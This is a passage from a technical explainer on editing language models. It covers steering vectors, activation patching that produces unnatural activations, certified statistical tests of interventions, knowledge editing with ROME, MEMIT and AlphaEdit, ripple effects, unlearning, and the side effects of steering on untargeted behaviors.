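| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Searching for better settings helped a great deal, but a quarter of the combinations still didn't get halfway. These figures are also optimistic, because they use the best score from each search. The best layer and the best number of attention heads varied widely between models and tasks. The method assumes that a few heads carry the task, but on the capital cities task, one Mistral model showed no effect until the vector included 128 heads, and its results kept improving up to 512, half of its heads.

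The third method, DoLa, adjusts the model's final word probabilities instead of its activations. It favors words that have become more likely between an earlier layer and the last one, on the theory that factual knowledge builds up gradually. On a test of truthfulness, it raised the accuracy of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama from 26% to 32%. It made no difference to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and it lowered the accuracy of the largest Qwen 2 model from 44% to 39%. Da Silva and colleagues found that right and wrong answers tended to become likely at the same layer, so comparing layers could do little to separate them.

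A comparison of models by number of layers, vocabulary size, type of attention and several other properties showed no clear pattern that would predict which ones respond to steering. For now, a developer has to test the method again on each new model.

### Activations that no input produces

An edit can also work for reasons that have little to do with how the network normally behaves. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common edits often push activations to places where ordinary inputs never put them. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Patching the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its center. The paper proved that with enough of these patches, some will land outside the natural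 region, unless the region is a box with its sides along the axes.

They also built a small network in which this matters. It has four activations $h_1, \dots, h_4$ and three neurons:

$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)$$

$$n_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The network answers A if any neuron is above zero, and B otherwise. Inputs of class A produce the activations $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ or $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, and inputs of class B produce $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ or $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. Neuron $n_3$ is zero in all four.

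To turn B into A, an editor adds the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. This changes $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ into $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. $n_1$ and $n_2$ stay at zero, but $n_3$ becomes 0.5, and the network answers A. The edit therefore works by switching on a neuron that no ordinary input switches on. On the other class B input, the same edit works through $n_1$, which class A inputs switch on. Checking only the network's answers would not reveal this difference.

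The patches that Makelov and colleagues studied also worked through dormant pathways, but the patches came from a search for directions that change the output. Here the editor only subtracted one average from another, one of the most common ways to make a steering vector.

The hidden neuron can also limit where the edit works. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a number $c$ that depends on the context. The network picks the highest of three scores:

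$$A = n_1 + n_2 + 0.5n_3, \qquad B = 0.25, \qquad C = n_3 + c - 1.$$

Without the edit, the input $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ leads to C only if $c$ is above 1.25. With the edit, $n_3$ is 0.5, so A scores 0.25 and wins its tie with B, but C beats both if $c$ is above 0.75. A developer who tested the edit only in contexts with $c$ below 0.75 would see it work every time, but a user with $c = 1$ would get C.

Leaving the natural region is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network's computation. If a matrix $W$ maps the added vector $v$ to zero, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, and the next step computes what it did before. In a residual stream, $v$ must leave the computation of every later block unchanged. An edit is also harmless if it changes a variable's size but not its sign, and only the sign matters. Changing the variable from 2 to 5 may create a combination of activations that never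 occurs naturally, but the output stays the same.

Whether an unnatural activation is a problem also depends on the purpose of the edit. Because the edit works through $n_3$, it can't be used as evidence of how the network normally recognizes class A, but a developer who only wants the answer A only has to worry about the unexpected C.

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by training patches with a penalty on the distance between patched activations and natural ones that have the same values of the high-level variables. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced this distance without lowering the patches' accuracy. In tests on small artificial networks, patches that stayed closer to natural activations in training also worked better on classes they had not been trained on. This is some evidence that staying close to natural activations helps an edit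 work in more cases, though a small distance doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

They left open how to tell harmful cases from harmless ones in general. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) takes up this problem and explains that it is hard because nobody knows which edits to a real network succeeded for the right reason, so there are no correct labels for testing a detector.

### What a successful test supports

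In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use Pearl's causal hierarchy to explain how much can be concluded when an edit works on every prompt in a test set. They illustrate the hierarchy's three levels with refusal.

| Level | Finding | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations at a layer predict refusal | That the layer computes refusal |
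| Intervention | Changing the activations changes refusal on the tested prompts | That this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work against new attacks |
| Counterfactual | On one harmful prompt that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | That the same change works on other prompts |

Evidence from one level doesn't settle questions at the next. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues showing that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data are compatible with more than one answer about interventions and counterfactuals.

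Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 papers on the internal workings of models and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. Typically, researchers had changed a model's behavior by patching and then reported finding "the" circuit for it. The count depends on how verbs such as "encodes" are read, and Joshi and colleagues assigned these to levels of claim strength by convention. They describe the work as a pilot study.

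They also say that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about activations, since a programmer can run the same prompt with and without the edit, using the same random seed. Claims about high-level variables, such as how dangerous a request looks, are harder to verify because someone must first find the activations that represent them.

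For an editor, the most useful part of their argument concerns transportability, the theory of when an effect measured in one population carries over to another. If an edit's success depends only on the type of prompt $z$, its success rate in a new setting is

$$\sum_z P(\text{success} \mid \text{edit}, z)\,P_{\text{new}}(z).$$

Suppose an edit works on 90% of English prompts and 20% of French ones. The same edit succeeds 83% of the time on a test set that is nine-tenths English and one-tenth French, but only 55% of the time if half the users write in English and half in French. A developer who knows the rate for each language can predict this drop, but can't predict what happens if users write in Polish, because nobody has measured the rate for Polish. Joshi and colleagues attribute well-known failures of knowledge editing, such as edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question,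 to similar unchecked assumptions about where an edit's effect holds.

Some researchers, including Nanda and colleagues, prefer a more pragmatic standard. They would pick a test task that resembles the real goal and judge methods by their results, without asking whether a vector is "really" the model's concept of honesty. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the test task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations under which a method would pass the test but fail at the real goal. The three-neuron network supports their point, since an edit can pass the test there through $n_3$. But the pragmatic standard is defensible when the test prompts are a random sample of what users will send, because statistics alone can then guarantee a success rate, whatever the mechanism.

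### A guarantee from random tests

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes how to obtain such a guarantee for any experiment that intervenes on a network and scores the result between 0 and 1.

1. State which inputs the claim is about, and with what probabilities they occur. Do the same for the interventions. A single fixed edit is allowed.
2. Choose the score $Y$, for example 1 if the edit worked and 0 if it didn't. The claim is then about the average $\theta$ of $Y$ over all those inputs and interventions.
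3. Draw $n$ random cases, run them, and compute the average score $\hat\theta$.
4. Put a margin around it. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 95% confidence and a margin of 5 percentage points, this takes 738 runs.

The formula assumes that the tester fixed $n$ in advance. Researchers usually watch the results and stop when they look good, which makes them more likely to report a lucky streak. To allow for this, Asiaee divides the permitted error $\delta$ among all possible stopping points, giving $6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$ to the $n$th. These shares add up to $\delta$, so the margins hold at every $n$ at once. This makes the margins wider. After 2,000 runs, the margin is about 7 points instead of 3.

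A betting method recovers most of this. For each possible value of $\theta$, the tester simulates bets that would make no money on average if that value were correct, and rules the value out if the bets multiply the starting money by $1/\delta$, or 20 times for 95% confidence. Wrong values are ruled out quickly when the scores vary little. In an experiment on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the margin after 2,000 runs was about half a point.

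In that experiment, the model had to name the person who receives a gift. Asiaee gave it corrupted prompts and patched in the activations of 13 attention heads from clean prompts. This restored 97.2% of the normal behavior on average. The betting method needed 102 runs to certify that the true average was at least 90%, and 357 to certify that it was at least 95%.

Testers may also concentrate on the interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they correct for it. If they try one kind of intervention three times as often as the stated probabilities call for, they weight each of its results by one third.

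The guarantee covers only the distribution that the tester stated. In one experiment, Asiaee compared a network that reads handwritten digits with a simplified model that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. The test swapped the values of randomly chosen neurons between two images, in both the network and the simplified model, and measured how often their answers agreed. They agreed 99% of the time when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A guarantee for the weaker intervention would have been correct but would not have helped predict the results of the stronger one. Asiaee therefore recommends reporting results for both weak and strong interventions.

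The guarantee also applies only to an average, so an edit with a certified success rate of 95% could fail on every prompt in Polish if those make up less than 5% of the total. As Asiaee acknowledges, the guarantee doesn't establish that the score measures the right thing or that the edit works through the intended mechanism.

Ruling out rare failures takes many tests. If an edit works on all of 1,000 random prompts, one can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. At that rate, a chatbot that has a million conversations a day could still fail almost 3,000 times daily.

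## Knowledge editing: rewriting one fact in the weights

Correcting a fact seems like the easiest surgical edit because it targets a single answer, and it seems clear which other answers should stay the same. Whether it is possible depends on how a network stores facts, and the best-known editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), began as a test of one theory of how that works.

### A layer as a store of facts

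Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact. They called their method causal tracing:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record every activation. The model predicts "Seattle".
2. Add random noise to the tokens for the Space Needle and run the model again. It usually loses the answer.
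3. Repeat the noisy run, but paste in a recorded activation from the first run, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Pasting in a single vector at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, restored 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward blocks mattered much more than attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers take a subject as input and output facts about it.

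A feed-forward block has two matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns a token's vector into a list of neuron activations $k$. The second, $W$, turns $k$ into $Wk$, which the block adds to the residual stream. ROME treats $k$ as a key and $Wk$ as the value stored under it. To make the model say that Pierre Curie, a physicist, worked in medicine, an editor does the following.

1. Find the key. Run the model on 50 short random texts that end in "Pierre Curie", and average $k$ at the last token. Call the result $k_*$.
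2. Find the new value. Search for a vector $v_*$ that, in place of the block's output at that token, makes the model complete "Pierre Curie's area of work is" with "medicine". The search also penalizes any change in how the model completes "Pierre Curie is a", to keep its other associations with him.
3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$, with as little change as possible to the values of other keys.

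The last step has an exact solution:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$ records which directions keys usually take. Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia text.

### What happens to the other facts

The formula also gives the effect on every other fact that goes through the same matrix. For another key $k$,

$$W'k - Wk = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*).$$

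The edit moves every affected value along the same line as the edited one, and the fraction is the size of that move relative to the edited value's. For $k = k_*$ it equals 1, so the edited fact gets exactly its new value. If $C$ is the identity matrix and both keys have length 1, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. A physicist whose key has a cosine of 0.3 with Curie's therefore gets 30% of the change toward medicine. That may be too little to change the model's answer, but only a key perpendicular to Curie's keeps exactly the same value.

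The real $C$ makes the edit shift common keys less and rare keys more. Suppose two-dimensional keys vary a lot along the first axis and little along the second, so that $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let $k_* = (1, 1)$. If $C$ were the identity matrix, the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ would each get 50% of the shift. With the real $C$, the common key $(1, 0)$ gets 1% and the rare key $(0, 1)$ gets 99%. This keeps the total damage on typical text low, because most of the damage falls on keys that rarely occur there.

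A single ROME edit does little damage to similar subjects. Meng and colleagues built a test set called CounterFact, with nearly 22,000 false facts to insert, and checked each edit on "neighbors", other subjects for which the old answer is true. For Curie, a neighbor would be another physicist. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer a higher probability than the inserted one on 78.1% of neighbor prompts. This fell to 75.4% after a ROME edit and to 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. The ROME edits also held on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. The neighbor test is the pass-or-fail kind that Liu and colleagues criticized, so it can miss smaller shifts.

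Other questions about Curie himself are a harder case, because they share his key. In these models, later tokens don't affect earlier ones, so the activations at "Curie" are the same whether the rest of the sentence is about his work or his birthplace. The edited matrix outputs $v_*$ in both cases, so ROME replaces everything this layer contributes about the subject, even though it is meant to change only one fact. The layer's information about his birthplace survives only if $v_*$ still encodes it, and only the penalty on changes to "Pierre Curie is a" encourages this.

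### Protecting facts in advance

Meng and colleagues designed ROME for single edits. Their next method, MEMIT, inserts thousands of facts by solving for all of them together and spreading the change over several layers. Put the keys of the new facts in a matrix $K_1$, the changes their values need in $R$, and a sample of existing keys in $K_0$. For a first batch of edits, the change to a layer is

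$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

The sample usually comes from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. Including it reduces the effect of $\Delta$ on familiar keys, but the formula still allows some error on old facts to improve accuracy on new ones.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, removed the compromise for the sampled keys. They multiply the change by a projection matrix $P$ that sends every sampled key to zero, so that

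$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

The layer now puts out the same values as before for all the sampled keys, however large the edit is.

Protecting one key from an edit can disturb another. Suppose two keys have length 1 and a cosine of 0.3, as before, with $k_* = (1, 0)$ for the edited fact and $k = (0.3, 0.954)$ for a protected one. The projected edit responds only to the part of $k_*$ perpendicular to $k$, which is $(0.91, -0.286)$. After rescaling, the edited fact gets its full shift and the protected fact gets none. A third key, $(0, 1)$, which nobody sampled, is perpendicular to $k_*$, so the plain edit would have left it alone. The projected edit moves it by $-0.286/0.91$, or 31% of the intended shift in the opposite direction.

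Protection also limits how much an edit can do. A result in Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, covers an edit that must leave a protected key exactly alone. If the edited key has length 1 and a cosine of $d$ with the protected one, and the change to the matrix can turn a key of length 1 into a shift of at most $B$, then the edited fact can move by at most

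$$B\sqrt{1 - d^2}.$$

At a cosine of 0.3, this is 95% of $B$, at 0.99 it is 14%, and with identical keys it is zero. Curie's birthplace and his field of work have identical keys, so this method can't change one while protecting the other.

Even for the sampled keys, the protection is only approximate. The sample has far more keys than the space has dimensions, so usually no direction is exactly perpendicular to all of them. Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the sampled keys use it, is below 0.01.

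They tested the method on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with 2,000 CounterFact edits, made in batches of 100. The scores in all three columns come from comparing the probabilities of two answers, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would score about 50% in each.

| Method | New answer preferred | New answer preferred when rephrased | Neighbors keep the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
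| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

After edits with ROME and MEMIT, the model did no better than guessing on neighboring facts. AlphaEdit did far better and inserted nearly every new fact, but scores on neighboring facts still fell by more than 21 points. Its proof about 100,000 sampled keys did not prevent this drop, because people ask about subjects outside the sample and small unintended changes add up over 2,000 edits.

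### Where a fact is, and where to edit it

ROME changed facts by editing the layers that causal tracing identified, which seemed to be good evidence that facts are stored in particular layers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a range of layers, edited the fact at each of those layers, and checked whether edits worked better where the tracing effect was larger.

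Edits did not work better at the layers where tracing found larger effects. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. The researchers then tried three more editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance. Even in the task they designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, always picking an early or middle layer would have worked better than following the tracing result.

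ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing was just as uninformative about success on rephrased questions and damage to neighboring facts.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. A large enough addition to the residual stream at layer 6 can outweigh a fact the model adds at layer 16. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They add that this would be surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers usually does serious damage, which suggests it matters where information enters the stream.

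A successful edit at some layer is therefore not evidence that the fact was stored there. Nor does finding a fact show where to edit it, because tracing locates the information during a normal run, while an edit's success depends on where a change has the most effect. Tracing still has some value, since it pointed to the last token of the subject's name, and editing at that token works better on average than editing at others. These results also don't show that facts are spread evenly through the network.

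This weakens the case for treating a fact as a module. If each fact had its own mechanism, an editor could remove the old fact by replacing that mechanism. An override leaves the old mechanism running and adds a stronger one, much as replacing the supposed carry variable changed Llama's sum without changing how it adds. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) found some sign that the old mechanism remains in models that reason at length before answering. In some cases, an edited model started with the right new word and then reasoned its way back to the outdated fact.

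### Consequences that should change

Editing one fact in a model should also change the answers that depend on it. If an edit changes who the model says is president of the United States, the model's answer about the first lady should change too. These consequences are part of the target behavior, and a test that counts every change beyond the edited fact as damage would give a better score to a model that contradicts itself.

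Cohen and colleagues (2023) coined the term "ripple effects" for the changes that spread from an edit, and built the RippleEdits benchmark to measure them. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's six measures. Four check whether the edit reaches facts that should change. For example, they test its logical consequences, questions that combine the new fact with another, and questions that use another name for the subject. The other two check whether unrelated facts stay the same. Existing editing methods got only about 20% of the logical consequences right.

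This is unsurprising because a rank-one edit spreads to other facts in proportion to how similar their keys are to the edited fact's key, whether or not the facts are logically related. ROME's edits also don't work in reverse. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Sometimes an edited model makes claims that fit the new fact but don't follow from it. After the edit to Pierre Curie's profession, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

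Huang and colleagues used RippleEdits to measure both wanted and unwanted changes from five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did, and 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. A fact was about as likely to change whether or not it was supposed to. AlphaEdit's rates were 66.8% and 71.2%, so its projection gave no visible protection here. Unwanted changes were more common when a protected fact's key was close to the edited one. Wanted changes were most common at moderate closeness, perhaps because it is hard to give different new answers to facts with nearly identical keys. These are correlations across edits, since the researchers did not vary closeness directly.

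Dong and colleagues use explicit rules to work out which other facts an edit should change. They mined 3,120 candidate rules from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and used a language model to select those that hold in general. One rule says that a person's mother is the spouse of that person's father. When someone edits Alice's father to be Carol, the system queries the model for Carol's spouse and then edits Alice's mother to match. With MEMIT on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this raised accuracy on the edits' logical consequences from 18.6% to 58.7%. It also lowered the success rate of the original edits from 99.8% to 90.0%, because MEMIT handles several edits to the same subject badly. An improved version of MEMIT kept that rate at 98.2%.

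Logic alone doesn't always determine what else should change after an edit. If an edit makes Alice and Carol siblings, they should have the same father, but whether Alice's father or Carol's should change depends on who adopted whom, which the edit doesn't specify. Some benchmark questions also rely on facts outside the edit. Suppose an edit changes which university someone graduated from, and the model is then asked which city that person studied in. If the model already had the wrong city for that university, it will fail the question even if it uses the edited fact correctly.

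### Predicting which facts will suffer

If edits spread through similarity, we should be able to predict the damage before making the edit. *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CLaRE. The method runs the model on two facts, takes the activations at the last token of each subject in one middle layer, and computes the cosine between them. A high cosine predicts that editing one fact will disturb the other.

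The CLaRE paper tested 1,000 pairs of facts on each of three models with five editing methods. The rank correlation between CLaRE's cosine and the actual disturbance was between 0.70 and 0.92. An earlier method, which compares how training on each fact would change the weights, had correlations of 0.31 to 0.69 and took almost three times as long. On Llama 3 with AlphaEdit, the correlation with the change in the right answer's log-probability was 0.70 for CLaRE and 0.34 for the earlier method. AlphaEdit's projection evidently does not stop an edit from disturbing similar facts more than dissimilar ones.

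These correlations are probably higher than an editor would see on random pairs, because the researchers chose the pairs to cover a wide range of effects. The measure also doesn't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones. Still, it takes little enough computation that an editor could compare a planned edit with thousands of facts and test or protect the most similar ones first. Some of these will have no obvious connection with the edit. In an example from Baser and colleagues, editing a political fact changes the model's answer about music.

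Popularity also affects which facts an edit damages. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built a graph of 432,562 facts about 100,015 people, places and other entities, and called a fact popular if many other facts in the graph have the same answer. They then taught four recent models false facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, and tested facts up to five links away that the model had previously answered correctly. All four models were more likely to get popular facts wrong than rare ones. False updates to popular facts also tended to cause more errors elsewhere, though this pattern was clear in only one model. Similar names explained very little of this.

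Their updates used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, so the result may not carry over to ROME or AlphaEdit. ROME's matrix $C$ protects common keys, and LoRA has no equivalent. The damage also extended far beyond closely related facts. In one experiment, the updates made Qwen3.5-9B wrong about 93.9% of the facts one link away and 74.6% of those five links away. After 100 updates from CounterFact, the same model failed 89.9% of the test questions it had previously answered correctly, although those questions shared no entities with the updates. Some of the correct answers about popular facts may also have been lucky guesses, since a model that often answers "the United States" will often be right.

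The finding led Zhang and colleagues to add a penalty for changing the model's answers to a small set of popular facts, chosen from parts of the graph unconnected to the update. In the experiment on Qwen3.5-9B, this reduced the average error rate over all five distances from 79.8% to 68.0%. Protecting randomly chosen facts reduced it to 74.7%, and protecting rare ones to 71.6%. Protecting popular facts helped most, but more than two-thirds of the nearby facts still became wrong.

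### Removing a whole topic

Some developers want to remove all of a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, which researchers call unlearning. This is a broader aim than changing one fact, and it is bound to damage related knowledge, because dangerous facts about anthrax, for example, build on ordinary biology. The important measure is how quickly the damage shrinks as topics become less related to the removed subject.

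Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured this in *RippleBench* for eight unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They extracted 584 topics from an existing test of knowledge related to biological weapons. For each topic, they ranked Wikipedia articles by similarity and had a language model write multiple-choice questions on articles ranging from closely related to almost unrelated. This produced about 353,000 questions.

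All eight methods did the most damage near the removed topics, and with nearly all of them, accuracy recovered as topics became less related. The recovery was smooth with ELM, while TAR and GradDiff did lasting damage at every distance. Earlier evaluations of the same edited models had reported little loss because they used a general knowledge test that doesn't measure accuracy on topics close to the removed ones.

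The methods also removed less knowledge than they seemed to. Accuracy fell much further on the original test questions than on new questions about the most closely related topics. Rinberg and colleagues take this to mean that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying knowledge. So an unlearned model can keep much of what the developer wanted to remove while losing some unrelated knowledge.

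They repeated the ELM test on three other model families, and tested another method, RMU, on one of them. The curves were nearly identical to those for Llama 3, so the researchers conclude that the pattern depends more on the unlearning method than on the model. If so, the network's structure does not make this much damage inevitable, and a different method might do less. But the curves may also be similar because the models learned from similar text and organize biology in similar ways. Averaging over hundreds of topics could also hide differences between the models.

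### Thousands of edits

A developer who relies on editing to keep a model current will need to do it repeatedly. Ren and colleagues offer a geometric argument for why the damage should build up. The activations in a layer vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the spread along the widest direction was about 40 million times the spread along the narrowest. If an edit moves the activations by $c$ along a direction where their typical size is $s$, the relative change is

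$$R = \frac{|c|}{s}.$$

A shift of 0.001 is negligible in a direction where the signal is typically around 10, but it is ten times the typical signal in a narrow direction where that signal is around 0.0001. If every edit pushes the same way along a narrow direction, $T$ edits multiply the relative change by $T$.

That is the worst case. If the pushes had random signs, the total would grow only with the square root of $T$, so 10,000 edits would multiply it by about 100. A large relative change along a narrow direction is also harmless if later layers ignore that direction, and Ren and colleagues say that their argument concerns fragility, not importance. Their main evidence is that models performed worse as the relative changes grew. For ROME, the rank correlations were around −0.9, but both quantities change as edits accumulate, so one need not cause the other. For AlphaEdit, the best method,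 none of the correlations was statistically significant, so the argument may describe how the older methods fail but so far doesn't explain AlphaEdit.

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed AlphaEdit's original success and neighbor scores at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, the share of inserted facts that the model preferred had fallen to between 48% and 49% on all four models tested, which is no better than guessing. By 10,000 edits, it had risen to 97.8% on GPT-J and 69.4% on Llama 3, while the other two models stayed near 48%. It is hard to see how more edits could restore lost facts, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation. The loss of general ability is clearer. Llama 3's score on a broad knowledge test fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 over the 10,000 edits, and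 its score on a test of when to refuse dropped sharply after about 5,000.

How well AlphaEdit works also depends on the model's design. On Qwen2.5-3B, 2,000 edits succeeded 99.8% of the time and lowered the neighbor score only from 84.0% to 80.0%, the best result of any model in the study. On Gemma 2 2B, the success rate was 45%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is an extra rescaling step that Gemma 2 applies after each feed-forward block, since AlphaEdit assumes that the new value reaches the residual stream unchanged.

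Most of these scores only compare the probabilities of two answers. Ren and colleagues instead had the models write out their answers, which another model graded. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after a series of edits to a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The retrieval method stores the new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, without changing any weights.

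| Method | Edited facts | Edited facts, rephrased | Unrelated facts | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Retrieval | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

After editing with AlphaEdit, the model scored 8.0 on unrelated facts, about half of the unedited model's score of only 15.5. Fewer than half of the edits succeeded. But AlphaEdit left the model's mathematical reasoning almost intact after 100 edits, whereas ROME's edits destroyed it. Retrieval did better on every measure, including reasoning about an edit's consequences, because a model can reason more easily from a fact in its prompt than from a change in one of its layers.

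Retrieval slows replies because the system has to search for facts and the model has to read a longer prompt. It also can't remove knowledge from the model, so anyone who runs the model without retrieval will get the old answers. For a developer who has to change the weights, the evidence supports making a few edits at a time, on a model design where the method is known to work, and then testing the facts that CLaRE ranks as most similar to the edited ones. The evidence doesn't support using the same method to keep a model up to date for years.

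## Steering: effects on behaviors nobody targeted

Steering a chatbot toward more initiative might change almost any of its other behaviors. This makes the side effects harder to anticipate than those of editing a fact, where a developer can list the other facts the edit is most likely to damage. The most direct way to find the side effects of steering is to steer one behavior at a time and measure all the others.

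### Making and applying a direction

Most steering directions are differences of means, which researchers make from pairs of prompts that express and suppress a behavior. Let $x_p^+$ and $x_p^-$ be the two prompts in pair $p$, and $h$ the activations at one layer on the prompt's last token. With $n$ pairs, the direction for behavior $i$ is the average difference, scaled to length 1:

$$\bar\delta_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\left[h(x_p^+) - h(x_p^-)\right], \qquad v_i = \frac{\bar\delta_i}{\|\bar\delta_i\|}.$$

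Averaging removes differences that vary from pair to pair. If one pair differs by $(3, 1)$ and another by $(1, -1)$, the average is $(2, 0)$, and the second coordinate cancels out. A difference that all the pairs share, such as a call for longer answers in every thorough prompt, remains in the average.

Ong and colleagues steer by adding $\alpha\,\bar n\,v_i$ to the activations at every token of the prompt and the reply, where $\bar n$ is the typical length of an activation vector at that layer. An $\alpha$ of 0.05 therefore adds a vector 5% as long as a typical activation. The largest $\alpha$ at which replies stayed coherent was between 0.008 and 0.06 on Gemma-3-4B, depending on the behavior, and between 0.3 and 0.8 on Qwen2.5-7B.

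### The cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues report their results in a cross-effect matrix, in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in behavior $j$ from steering behavior $i$. The diagonal entries are the intended effects, and the rest are side effects. If each behavior had its own mechanism and each steering direction acted on only one mechanism, every off-diagonal entry would be zero.

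They filled in the matrix for 67 behaviors on three models, as follows.

1. Find the widest range of strengths, from negative to positive, at which the replies stay coherent.
2. Steer at five strengths across that range. At each strength, collect four replies to each of 96 prompts.
3. Have another language model, Gemma-4-31B, score every reply on all 67 behaviors, nearly all of them on a scale from 1 to 4.
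4. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the scores for behavior $j$ as the strength increases. Average the slopes over the prompts and multiply by the width of the range.

Each entry is the total change in a score from the strongest suppression of the steered behavior to its strongest amplification. The prompts included vague requests, coding problems, messages from angry customers and borderline-harmful questions, because a behavior can change only where it has a chance to appear. Each model produced about 128,000 replies. Some directions did not reliably change the behavior they were meant to steer, so the researchers left out those rows but kept the behaviors as columns.

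| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviors with a working direction | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Share of pairs with a significant effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of a significant effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of significant effects above 0.5 | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Steering one behavior changed between 22 and 33 others on average. On Gemma-3-4B, steering the model's initiative changed 36 others, while steering its detection of harmful intent changed only 9.

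Whether these edits count as surgical depends on how much change in other behaviors is acceptable. If the limit is half a point, about 2% of the pairs fail on Gemma-3-4B and about 11% on the two larger models. There are 66 other behaviors to protect, so a typical edit changes one or two of them too much on Gemma-3-4B and about seven on the larger models.

Several checks suggest that the effects are real. Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, though this was a small test. Two halves of the prompts gave similar matrices, with rank correlations from 0.73 to 0.86, and a judge from another model family ranked replies almost identically. Reply length explained at most 19% of the variation in the effects. The evidence is weakest on agreement with human judgment. One of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's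 scores, and the ratings agreed closely with those scores on only four behaviors.

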